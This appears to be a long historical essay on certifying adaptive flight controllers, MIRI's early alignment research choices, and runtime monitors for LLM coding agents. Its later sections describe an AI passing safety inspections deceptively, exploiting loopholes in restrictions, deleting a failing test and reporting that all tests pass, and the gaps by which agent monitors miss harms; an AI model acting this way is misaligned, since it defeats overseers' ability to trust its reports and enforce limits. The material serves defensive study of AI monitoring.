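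NASA commissioned a broader survey from Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) sorts the adaptive and intelligent algorithms proposed for civil aviation into categories and identifies the certification problems of each. It traces the barrier to certification to the principle that developers must completely specify and verify correct behavior before a system operates. A conference paper from the same project, also by Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues and with the same title, offers strategies for reducing these problems. Like the FAA study, this work treats online learning as something engineers might eventually certify, at least in restricted forms.

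### Whether a proof can replace tests

Wilkinson and colleagues wanted to move much of the burden from testing to analysis. They described the difficulty of testing as "insuperable unless guided by analysis." DO-178C, which RTCA issued in December 2011, made this easier than DO-178B had, because its supplements explain how developers can use mathematical models and formal proofs as evidence. Engineers would first use a mathematical model to prove that the design has the required safety properties, then use the same model to choose test cases and predict the correct results. Those predictions would address the problem that testers don't know what output to expect from a controller that has been learning.

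The plan also needs two techniques that did not exist in 2016. Testers of ordinary software divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and test a few from each group. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a similar way to divide up everything a controller might learn, and a measure of how much of it the tests had covered. If engineers could show that every gain between 2 and 4 gives acceptable behavior for the same reason, one test in that range could represent all of them. Even then, the number of combinations to test grows quickly, from five for one gain with five such ranges to nearly ten million for ten gains with five ranges each.

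Jacklin had much less faith in proofs. The mathematics of Lyapunov's method was sound, but Jacklin thought it might never provide the assurance that certification requires. Damage can make the proof's model of the aircraft wrong, and the proof doesn't show how soon the system settles. Few engineers or officials can follow such a proof, so it may not persuade the people who have to approve the system.

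The last objection can be partly answered. Tools like those in DARPA's HACMS program can check each step of a proof, which leaves officials to judge the assumptions. But the other two objections apply to those assumptions, and no proof checker can establish whether a damaged wing still behaves as the model predicts.

In their FAA study, Wilkinson and colleagues named L1 adaptive control as a technique with proven stability and convergence. But two years earlier, Ortega and Panteley had argued that on simple vehicles an L1 controller ends up behaving like a fixed one. If they were right, L1's guarantees are strongest in the cases where an aircraft has the least need for a learning controller.

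Jacklin expected certification to rely more on detailed simulation, since DO-178B already gives credit for it. But rare failures are hard to assess in simulation. Certification authorities often want failure rates below one in a billion for a system without a backup. Supporting that rate by counting alone would take about three billion simulated runs without a failure, by the calculation used earlier for small numbers of flights, and the result would still depend on the model.

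Redundancy, the usual way to reach very low failure rates, is also harder to use with learning systems. DO-178B favors two systems that compute the same thing by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two learning controllers might both save a damaged aircraft in different ways, and their commands would then disagree even if neither had failed.

Researchers agreed more about safety cases. Rushby proposed them for adaptive systems because an explicit argument can deal with designs that existing standards don't anticipate. Wilkinson and colleagues made a safety case the first step of their recommended process, before system design and software checks. Jacklin thought a safety case could supplement DO-178B, and cited the use of safety cases in Europe's nuclear industry. But Jacklin doubted that showing developers had followed every best practice was the same as showing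 the system was safe, and noted that software can follow DO-178B and still be unsafe.

Jacklin saw only two ways to deal with a controller that nobody could prove reliable in every condition: require less of it or monitor it in flight. For monitoring, NASA had developed a tool that estimates how much confidence to place in a neural network's output. It had also measured the stability of its X-38 test vehicle in flight by adding small movements to the elevator and rudder. Such measurements could provide the stability margins that Lyapunov proofs leave out for an adaptive controller, but the controller's next update could change those margins.

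### Approving only frozen systems

Aviation authorities have since taken a narrower approach, requiring software to stop learning before it flies. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Developers train learned AI before release, and it stays the same in use until they release a new version. Learning AI keeps changing in service (online learning). A learned system can go through much the same cycle as other aviation software, with assurance before release and a review of each new version, while a learning system would need assurance that continues as it operates. The roadmap sets out the agency's plans and principles, but it isn't a regulation or an approved way to certify either kind.

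Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval and leaves out online learning. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal provisions for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have worked since 2019 on a joint process for certifying aircraft products that use machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). They limited the first version to models trained offline.

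NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) addresses what evidence developers should give a certification authority and how they should produce it.

US defense policy leads to a similar result through its testing rules. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic tests before a system enters service. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the January 2023 version, a system must be tested and evaluated again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. The policy doesn't ban online learning, but a weapon that changed itself every few seconds could never finish its tests, so developers have a strong reason to freeze the software and update it between missions.

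No civil aircraft had a certified flight controller that learns online when Jacklin looked in 2008, and Wilkinson and colleagues found no adaptive controllers of the kind they studied in commercial aircraft in 2016. There is probably still none, because the guidance that the FAA and EASA published in 2024 offers no established route to approval. Wilkinson and colleagues do list one production weapon with adaptive control, a guided bomb called the Joint Direct Attack Munition. Military customers will therefore accept an adaptive controller in some uses, but a bomb carries no passengers and flies once, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what an airline would need.

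Freezing solves the problem that learning poses under DO-178B and DO-178C, because the software that flies is the same software that engineers tested. Engineers still can't check a neural network on every image or sensor reading it might receive. A frozen network also can't relearn how the aircraft behaves after a failure its developers never imagined, which is the ability that first attracted engineers to adaptive control. It can still respond to damage if its training included something similar.

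### Certifying the monitor and the backup

The other approach lets an untrusted controller fly and asks the authority to approve the software that can overrule it. In the slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby called this "a way out" of the difficulties with adaptive control. The design is Simplex, with a Lyapunov function as a guardrail around the region that the certified controller protects. Rushby wrote that engineers "sort of" knew how to certify it.

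The guardrail works less well for a damaged aircraft, which the certified controller may be unable to fly. Rushby would then remove the guardrail and let the adaptive controller work freely, but something has to decide when the damage is bad enough to do this. He thought that nobody could certify an automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one. Wilkinson and colleagues saw a related problem with controllers that adjust their own parameters directly. If the learning fails, engineers may have no safe set of parameters to return to, in which case approval depends entirely on analysis done before the flight.

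ASTM International, a standards organization, published F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance, in 2017. The first edition covered unmanned aircraft with "complex functions," meaning software too complicated for conventional assurance. A 2021 revision broadened the title from unmanned aircraft to aircraft in general. The standard gives developers a common method, but an authority still has to accept it for a particular aircraft and approve the limits the monitor enforces.

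NASA and the FAA paid for a comparison of this approach with ordinary practice. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) describes how developers might certify the flight and propulsion controls of an electric aircraft concept from Uber's air taxi project, Elevate. The runtime assurance example is the automatic landing function of the aircraft, which would take off and land vertically.

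Under the conventional plan, developers would build the automated landing software to a high level of assurance. Under the alternative, they would build the monitor, the switch and a simpler control mode to that level, and the automated software to a lower one. If the monitor rejected the automated mode, a trained pilot would fly the simpler one.

For certification, the simpler mode counts as the primary system even if the aircraft rarely uses it. Peterson and colleagues found a precedent in FAA guidance on brakes. An aircraft's mechanical brakes count as primary because they meet the safety requirements, even if the aircraft mostly uses electronic brakes, which work better.

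They then counted the software activities, such as reviews and checks, that each plan would require.

| Standard of confidence | Conventional plan | Runtime assurance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for small airplanes | 880 | 848 | 3.6% |
| Stricter rules, as for small helicopters | 1,024 | 983 | 4.0% |

Both plans also required 110 activities at the level of the aircraft and its systems, so the overall reduction was 3 to 4 percent. That is too small to justify a new architecture, especially because the count gives every activity equal weight. A few difficult calculations of the monitor's safety boundaries could use up the time saved on 32 simpler tasks. Peterson and colleagues acknowledged that defining these boundaries would take substantial work, and recommended a further study to measure it.

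The larger saving would come when developers later improve the automated software, because they wouldn't have to validate the monitor again. Peterson and colleagues estimated that an update might need as little as one-seventh of the usual activities. The estimate comes from a hypothetical case, but the reasoning is sound as long as the monitor's assumptions still hold after the update. If a conventional update takes 700 hours and one with runtime assurance takes 100, developers who spent 3,000 extra hours on the boundaries would recover them after five updates.

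The example also depends on a skilled pilot. Peterson and colleagues assumed that air taxi companies would begin with highly trained pilots and later use minimally trained ones, who would rely on the automation. These later pilots could not safely take over in the simpler mode, so it would no longer work as a backup. They suggest that companies could collect flight data in the early years and use it to certify the automated software as the primary system. But then developers would have to give the complex software the full assurance that the architecture had let them avoid.

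Peterson and colleagues also describe the reverse arrangement, in which a certified controller flies normally and an adaptive one takes over only after damage that the certified controller can't handle. The FAA has a policy for equipment that improves safety but isn't required for certification, and they think an adaptive backup might qualify. The learning controller would then be used when it could help most, since the alternative may be a crash. But Rushby's objection applies here too, because a false alarm would give control of an undamaged aircraft to a controller that no authority had found safe enough to fly it.

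## What early alignment researchers read and decided, 2013 to 2016

By 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was asking some of the Air Force's questions about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), software that could pursue goals across a very wide range of situations. Nobody had built AGI, but MIRI worried about it and wanted to know how anyone could trust such software after it had changed itself. MIRI published interviews with verification specialists and edited transcripts of its strategy talks. Its staff knew about HACMS, Simplex and Gordon's proofs before they published their technical agenda at the end of 2014, so ignorance doesn't explain why they passed over this research.

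### Proofs, statistics and a change of context

On October 27, 2013, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, met three people who had doubts about its strategy. They were Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved.

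In MIRI's transcript of the meeting, Muehlhauser compared safe AI to autopilot software. Engineers design an autopilot differently from a program that only has to solve a problem cheaply, because they need guarantees about its behavior. He also cited Mars missions, in which engineers prove some properties, test others statistically and add redundant hardware. Steinhardt thought a Mars rover was a poor model because it works in a restricted environment. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligent system would need far more work, and Yudkowsky named two difficulties that the comparison leaves out.

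One was a change of context. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees as long as the next trial resembled the earlier ones. After a thousand independent trials without a failure, he would accept that the next had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. (The 95 percent upper limit is three in a thousand, calculated as for the test flights.) But an AI that passes 10,000 tests and then becomes much more capable is no longer in the situation the tests sampled.

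His example was an AI that makes people happy, but only because its real goal is to make them smile. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them and ignores happiness. To make people smile in the first place, the AI would need a detailed model of people, and Steinhardt and Amodei found it implausible that such a system would have so crude a goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal because they had inferred it from the AI's past behavior.

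The other difficulty was self-modification. Suppose each change an AI makes to itself has an independent probability *p* of corrupting its goals. The chance that the goals survive *n* changes is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each change has an independent one in a thousand chance of corrupting the goals, they have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand changes. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the part of the AI that approves changes to work like a theorem prover, so that the risk wouldn't build up. He didn't expect anyone to prove theorems about the outside world, which the AI would have to reason about with probabilities.

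Steinhardt preferred statistical methods throughout. He thought they could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. The most capable systems since then have been large neural networks that learn statistically, so he was right about what would scale. But that doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that test results may no longer apply after the context changes. Flight engineers face the same problem when damage takes an aircraft outside the conditions they tested.

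### What the specialists advised

Muehlhauser also interviewed people who worked on verification professionally. On January 10, 2014, MIRI (2014) posted a conversation with Kathleen Fisher, the DARPA program manager behind HACMS. In Iskander's *Professor Kathleen Fisher* (2018), she recalls going to DARPA with the idea of applying the mathematical methods behind seL4 and a verified C compiler to operating-system software. MIRI posted *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014) later in January 2014. Vassev studied self-adaptive systems at the University of Limerick and had worked with NASA. MIRI's *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014) is about SAFE, another DARPA project, which redesigned hardware and software together to resist cyberattacks.

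Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center had written with Jacklin about certifying adaptive flight software. In MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, he explains a system that writes aerospace software and proves it safe at the same time. The program that writes the code and the program that finds the proofs each have tens of thousands of lines, too many to verify. Schumann's team therefore treated both as untrusted and relied on a small program that checks each finished proof. He compared this to factoring a large number, where finding the factors is hard but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Sha had made a similar point about Simplex, using sorting as the example.

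A proof can pass the checker and still be about the wrong thing, because engineers have to trust the safety policy and the mathematical description of the domain. In Schumann's experience, a formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug, and he expected the specification of any reasonably complex program to have at least as many bugs as the code. He recommended combining proofs with testing and with monitors that watch the software as it runs. Muehlhauser asked whether anyone had measured how much safer formal methods make software. Schumann knew of no such test and said an unbiased one would be very hard to carry out.

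Muehlhauser also asked Schumann about rules like Weld and Etzioni's for machines that deal with people. Schumann thought formal methods were strong enough for some complex systems, such as the automatic trains on Line 14 of the Paris Metro. But he pointed to the midair collision near Überlingen, in which pilots received conflicting instructions from their collision-avoidance system and air traffic control. Engineers had analyzed the collision-avoidance system in detail, but accurately modeling how people behave around such a system was still a big unsolved problem. He thought researchers had a lot to solve before they could even discuss "global properties like the laws of robotics."

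Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, recommended that vehicles and robots use a separate program for high-level decisions and other modules for planning and control. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, he describes how engineers verify the decision-making program and keep it as small as possible. People can still read its rules when there are many of them, but the proof methods don't scale as well. Fisher also saw a trend toward adding a "governor" that assesses a robot's proposed actions before the robot takes them, which is close to runtime assurance.

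He gave an example of how quickly a realistic rule becomes difficult. Engineers might want to prove that a robot will reply to a question within 30 seconds with a probability of at least 80 percent. This rule combines probability with a deadline, and Gordon's rules could include neither. If the rule also had to cover what the robot believes and intends, engineers would need a combination of logics that nobody had yet studied in much detail.

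The summary of MIRI's interview about the seL4 proof includes the blunter point that nobody could make a system safe if its behavior were truly unexpected. Overall, this advice was encouraging about small programs with clear rules, but much less so about anything resembling AGI.

### Whether to start from today's machines

On January 21, 2014, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser discussed how MIRI might interest more researchers in its work. MIRI (2014) paraphrased the conversation before publishing it, so the document is a better guide to their positions than to their wording.

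Steinhardt suggested starting from the fact that people increasingly relied on autonomous systems and that badly engineered ones cause harm. Muehlhauser had already drafted an article along those lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs." Some people disliked the approach because they feared it would lead researchers to work on problems of little value, but Muehlhauser thought it was worthwhile anyway.

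Steinhardt also wanted researchers to think about a sliding scale of complexity, from the systems of the time to those of a few decades later, instead of reasoning abstractly about AGI. A hard problem is easier to make progress on when it is approached as a series of steadily harder ones. He acknowledged the risk that the easy end might need an entirely different kind of work from the hard end.

Muehlhauser expected that to be common. He saw a self-improving AGI as a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because it would be too capable for developers to simply test it, turn it off, adjust it and test it again. Nearly all the evidence in flight research came from that cycle.

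Muehlhauser and Steinhardt disagreed less on technical questions. Muehlhauser could imagine an AI with a small verified core that makes the decisions, surrounded by unverified software for vision and movement, much as seL4 runs beneath unverified drivers. He thought that in a couple of decades engineers might verify a core a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4, or have a computer generate one from a specification. He suspected that generating programs this way might be more useful than MIRI's decision theory research, though he wasn't sure, and Steinhardt shared that suspicion.

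Steinhardt's main reservation was the one Schumann had. Specialists were already fairly good at proving that a program satisfies formal requirements, but writing requirements that match what people want was much harder. Few researchers worked on this problem because they knew it was hard and saw no promising approach. Steinhardt named it first when Muehlhauser asked where he would send new talent. He added that he wasn't certain anyone needed to *prove* AI systems safe.

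In early 2014, MIRI's executive director was seriously considering a program that would have kept MIRI close to the aerospace and software verification communities. One reason he gave for hesitating was that people at MIRI's workshops who treated the problems as interesting puzzles could spend all day very near the right topic and contribute nothing useful, while by far the most progress had come from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result.

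### Why MIRI left verification to others

In August 2014 MIRI set out its position in a blog post, *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*. The post begins its argument by quoting a 2012 paper by Hinchman and colleagues on flight-critical systems, which said that testing every state and input of an autonomous system was becoming impossible. That paper quotes the Air Force's *Technology Horizons* on the lack of verification methods. MIRI reasoned that if engineers couldn't fully test an autonomous aircraft, they would have even more trouble with a machine meant to act in any domain.

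MIRI then divided potential research into two kinds. *Verification-directed* research would develop tools for showing that a future system meets its specification. MIRI's examples were extensions of incremental reverification (the method of Gordon, later named Spears), clean-slate designs like HACMS and SAFE, larger libraries of verified code, and better interfaces for model checkers. *Requirements-directed* research would work out what people should want from an AGI and build simple mathematical models of agents with those properties. Its topics included stable goals in agents that modify themselves, ways for an agent to learn what its users value, and fail-safes such as Simplex.

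MIRI described the two as complementary but mostly chose the second. It would start new lines of research "rather than building on current formal verification methods."

One reason was that proofs can't establish that a system is safe if nobody understands what kind of system they want. This is MIRI's best argument, and it matches what Schumann and Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser. Honeywell came to a similar view of adaptive flight software in its study for the FAA.

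MIRI also argued that its chosen areas were much less crowded. The technical agenda that followed, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), made neglect by other researchers an explicit criterion. Soares and Fallenstein also looked for problems that were open to immediate progress, mattered for alignment in particular, and couldn't safely be handed over to an AI later. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out, primarily because "a vibrant community is already actively studying the topic."

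That was true of verification for ordinary programs but less true for learning systems. In 2014 Reluplex was still three years away, and Gordon had left the repair of failed plans to future research. A small group of mathematicians looking for neglected problems could have found some in the verification of learning systems.

The third reason has no real counterpart in flight control. An AGI would need a good model of its surroundings, including its developers. It might work out that it could pursue its goal better if it passed their safety inspections, and choose behavior that makes it look safer than it is. MIRI stressed that this "deception" needn't resemble human lying, since the program need only find that a person's mistaken belief is useful.

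The learning networks on NASA's F-15 had no model of the test team, so engineers could interpret test results without worrying that the networks had recognized a test and changed their behavior. If a system might do this, passing more tests does little to show how it will behave outside them.

Runtime assurance is less exposed to this problem because in principle its guarantee holds even if the controller is trying to crash the aircraft, as long as the specification is complete and the monitor is protected. But MIRI warned that a general agent might use its problem-solving ability to find loopholes in such restrictions. HACMS had tested software against skilled attackers looking for loopholes, but those attackers were people outside the system, and the software's goals weren't in question.

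Soares and Fallenstein illustrate loophole-finding with an experiment by Bird and Layzell. A genetic algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit produced one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this design. Control engineers would call the radio signals unmodeled dynamics. Unmodeled dynamics disrupted the controller in Rohrs's counterexample, but the genetic algorithm exploited them.

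### When the checker changes too

MIRI's research on self-modification dealt with a harder case than Gordon's, though it looks like a continuation of that work. Gordon's agents change their plans but always use the same model checker. MIRI asked what happens when an agent also replaces the part of itself that does the checking.

Write □*S* for "the agent's proof system can prove *S*," where *S* might be the statement that a certain action is safe. Before handing over to a successor with the same proof system, the agent would like to know that whatever the successor proves is true:

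□*S* → *S*, for every statement *S*

The obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a sufficiently powerful proof system can prove □*S* → *S* for some statement *S*, it can already prove *S*. A system that could prove the formula for every *S* would therefore prove everything, including both "this action is safe" and "this action is not safe."

The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but that successor can trust only one with a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before. MIRI called this the *Löbian obstacle*. Its researchers also found a related difficulty, the *procrastination paradox*, in their simplified models of self-modifying agents.

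An aircraft doesn't need to replace its own verifier, so flight researchers had no reason to study this obstacle. Its importance for AI depends on whether a future system would rewrite its own verifier and require a proof before doing so. Developers of current AI models generally train a new model and test it without requiring a proof from the old one, so the obstacle has had little practical effect.

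It is also unclear whether this research responded to anything the verification specialists advised. According to the October 2013 transcript, one of MIRI's mathematical projects, on how a system could reason about its own beliefs using probabilities, began at a workshop in November 2012, more than a year before the interviews with Kathleen Fisher and Vassev. The August 2014 post may therefore explain a choice that MIRI had already largely made.

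In the October transcript, Muehlhauser also gave two motives that the published agenda leaves out. He said that technical research attracted stronger thinkers than strategy research did and got more attention from academics. These were reasons to do technical work of some kind, and they don't explain why MIRI preferred logic to verification. They do suggest that MIRI, as a small organization, chose problems partly to attract the people it hoped to recruit.

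### The 2015 priorities and *Concrete Problems*

The research priorities that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter were broader than MIRI's agenda and gave verification a central place. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the computer science into verification, validity, security and control. They stated the form of a verification theorem in one line:

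If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ.

A verified system can still do harm if φ, the assumption about its environment, is false in the real world, or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Nobody can prove that ψ is right, because that would take a separate formal definition of what people want.

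They discuss adaptive control in one sentence. They call it, along with research on cyber-physical systems (machines that combine software with physical parts) and on hybrid and robotic systems, "highly relevant" but subject to "the same difficulties." In the preceding paragraph, they explain that designers use learning because they only partly know the environment, and that learning makes verification harder. The guarantees from statistical learning theory mostly require unrealistic conditions and far too many examples.

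A simple guarantee of this type shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a learner chooses one of |*H*| possible rules, and its choice fits all *m* of its training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases if

*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 2.2 billion examples. The guarantee would also require new cases to come from the same source as those examples, which is not true for an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail.

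Russell and colleagues and the MIRI post drew on some of the same research but used it differently.

| Earlier research | MIRI, August 2014 | Russell and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS | A model for software designed to be easy to verify | An example of recent progress in verification |
| Spears (Gordon) | A reverification method to extend | A reference for "partial programs" |
| Simplex | A possible fail-safe for AGI | — |
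| Weld and Etzioni | An example of a rule that people learn easily and programmers can't easily write | A warning that society will reject agents nobody can make safe |
| Adaptive control theory | — | "Highly relevant," with the same difficulties |
| Verification of neural networks | — | Three works, by Pulina and Tacchella, by Taylor, and by Schumann and Liu |

Russell and colleagues cite Spears's 2006 chapter for the idea of a partial program, in which the designer fixes part of the structure and the agent learns the rest. They don't mention reverification or her results on which changes can be known in advance to be safe. Someone counting citations would record this as influence on alignment research, but the paper doesn't discuss the idea most specific to her work.

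The two documents aren't independent evidence of interest, either. Russell and colleagues thank Muehlhauser for feedback in their 2015 paper, and he had spent the previous year interviewing people in this field. Some of the paper's references may have come from him, though the acknowledgment doesn't prove it.

A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, repeats the passage on adaptive control but adds that good software engineering practices might turn out to be a better way than formal verification to gain confidence in large AI systems. Even if proofs were better in the long run, they might be too expensive for the teams closest to building a superintelligent system. In that case, the survey suggests studying which kinds of bugs would be most dangerous, such as number overflows that ordinary tests miss, and improving the quality of popular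 machine learning libraries. The Future of Life Institute also placed adaptive control theory near verification on a map of research topics.

Amodei and Steinhardt returned to the question in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), written with four other machine learning researchers. As Steinhardt had recommended to Muehlhauser, they started from existing machine learning systems and asked how these might cause accidents. The paper's five problems include harmful side effects, rewards that a system can exploit, and situations that differ from the training data.

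In a short discussion of related fields, Amodei and colleagues praised researchers on cyber-physical systems for formally verifying an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But they noted that this community had paid little attention to modern machine learning, for which formal verification was often infeasible. That was a fair description in 2016, when image classifiers already had millions of parameters, far more than even Reluplex could handle a year later.

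This is a more practical reason than MIRI's. MIRI thought other people were already taking care of verification, whereas Amodei and colleagues doubted that it would work on the systems they cared about. Their doubt is a reason to set aside proofs about whole networks, but it applies much less to runtime assurance, which was designed for controllers that nobody can verify. They wrote only a few sentences about this neighboring field, too few to show whether they had considered runtime assurance and rejected it or had never looked at it closely.

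## Attempts to apply these methods to language models

The doubts that Amodei and colleagues had about formal verification apply even more strongly to a *language model*, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Network checkers can prove narrow properties of image classifiers, but most language models are far larger, and nobody can describe every acceptable answer to a question as a range of output numbers. Runtime assurance avoids these problems because its guarantee holds whatever the untrusted controller proposes. Engineers still have to supply everything else, including the monitor's measurements and the backup.

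A *coding agent* is a good test of these methods. It is a language model that writes programs, runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. The model is normally a frozen system, but its behavior still changes during a task because it depends on everything the agent has read, which may include instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page.

### Files, money and beliefs

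Suppose a company lets a coding agent repair its software but routes all the agent's commands and messages through a monitor first. The agent could delete irreplaceable files, overspend on rented computers, or mislead the person it works for.

| Part | Deleting files | Spending money | Misleading the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Files and their stored copies | Charges so far and the current rate | The user's beliefs, which nobody can measure |
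| Forbidden set | A protected file has no surviving copy | Charges exceed the limit | No exact definition |
| Environment model | What each command does to the files | Prices and shutdown time | How this person will interpret a message |
| Backup action | Restore the copy | Shut down the computers | No message that is always safe |
| Margin before harm | The command hasn't run yet | Money left under the limit | Unknown |

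The rule about files is close to Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint. The weak point is the environment model, because a short script can delete a folder without containing an obvious delete command. Engineers can avoid predicting which scripts delete files by making the storage system keep the old version of every file the agent changes. Any deletion is then reversible, provided the agent can't reach the stored versions.

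The same reasoning applies to spending as to the diving aircraft. If the agent is renting 40 computers at $3 an hour each and a shutdown takes ten minutes, the company will pay another $20 after the monitor triggers the shutdown. With a limit of $500, the monitor must trigger it at $480. If the agent could rent 60 more computers just after the trigger, the extra cost could reach $50, so the monitor would have to trigger the shutdown at $450.

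Runtime assurance is almost no help when an agent misleads its user. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test and reports that all the tests pass. The report is true, but the user now wrongly believes that the software works. A specification would have to distinguish misleading reports from merely short ones, and the difference depends on what the user already knows and plans to do. Silence isn't a safe backup either, because a user who expects to hear about problems will take it as good news.

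Engineers can still deal with parts of the problem. For example, the monitor could run the original tests itself and attach the results to the agent's report. That would replace one of the agent's claims with a measurement, but the agent could mislead in many other ways.

A clear rule can define some harms that no backup can undo, since nobody can take back an email that a stranger has read. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists four features of agents that the classical theory of monitors does not handle well: their effects can be irreversible, their actions can carry unlimited amounts of data, untrusted text can steer what they propose, and a judgment such as "this message contains private data" can be wrong. The paper uses the word "certified" only for guarantees that take such judgments as given, or for limits on risk under stated statistical assumptions.

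### Checking each action against rules

Researchers have built monitors of this kind for the harms they can define. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which users write rules for agents. Each rule specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response, and the checks take milliseconds. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot if it isn't. Other rules require the user's permission, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider.

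Wang and colleagues tested a coding agent on 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them and refused the rest. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run, which left 275 blocked.

The rules missed 89 programs. Most belonged to two categories in which, on inspection, the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91 percent of the programs. They flagged only three of 25 programs with side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long a calculation takes.

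The 91 percent result is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks the test covered. The agent ran no code for any of the 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the test doesn't show whether the rules would have prevented those deletions. Because every instruction was risky, the results also don't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

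The robot test did include safe tasks, and the share the robot completed fell from 58.6 percent without the rules to 54.3 percent with them, a relative drop of about 7 percent. Without the rules, the robot carried out 79 percent of the instructions that risked breaking something and 29 percent of those that risked a fire. With them, it carried out no hazardous instruction in any of ten categories.

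Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code and 71 percent of the robot's hazards. In a driving simulator, they kept the car within the law in five of eight scenarios, whereas the handwritten rules had succeeded in all eight.

Enforcing rules can help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines agents that break a policy without anyone noticing and corrupt a database so badly that they can't finish the task. Short checks on the proposed action and the current database can block the mistake, which raises the success rate.

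A rule about single actions can miss a harm that takes several steps. For example, an agent might read a secret file, summarize it and email the summary, and each step might look acceptable on its own. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks where data came from through any number of steps and across several agents, so a rule can forbid emailing anything derived from the file.

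This works only if the monitor has a record of those connections. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested multi-step rules on recorded attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. The rules' effectiveness depended as much on what the recordings contained as on what the rule language could express. For example, if a log doesn't record that a summary came from a secret file, even a correct rule can't stop the email.

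### Proving that the rules are right

The rules themselves may contain mistakes, and several groups have tried to rule these out with proofs. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use a language model to turn a written policy into a short program and a set of formal conditions. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. After testing the program, it uses a verifier to try to prove a statement of the form

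{*P*} program {*Q*}

VeriGuard tries to prove that if condition *P* holds before a program runs, the program will finish and condition *Q* will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, a language model revises the program or the conditions. Once the proof succeeds, the program checks every action an agent proposes. When it finds a violation, VeriGuard can end the task, block the action, withhold the tool's result, or tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan.

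One test set covers access to the records of intensive care patients. Suppose the policy bars nurses from a billing database. The verifier can prove that the program denies every request in which the role is "nurse" and the database is "billing." But when the agent is in use, a language model fills in the role and the database from the available information. If the model records a nurse as a physician, the verified program will correctly apply the policy to the wrong facts and grant access.

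*Tether* (2026) extends the proof to sequences of actions. Its authors write the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every proof. For any sequence of actions *a*, of any length, they want to prove that

the state after *a* is not a forbidden state

A language model writes a proof or looks for a counterexample. The proof goes one step at a time, as in the runtime assurance theorem. One of the properties to be proved is that secret data never reach the text the agent works from.

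*Agenra* (2026) also uses Lean, for the code that authorizes an agent's actions, and states what the proofs leave out. Users still have to trust the scanners that judge content, the outside tools the agent uses and the people who approve its requests. The monitor can check that an approval exists and that the agent hasn't already used it, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it. Similarly, a verified aircraft monitor still depends on an accurate altimeter.

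### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

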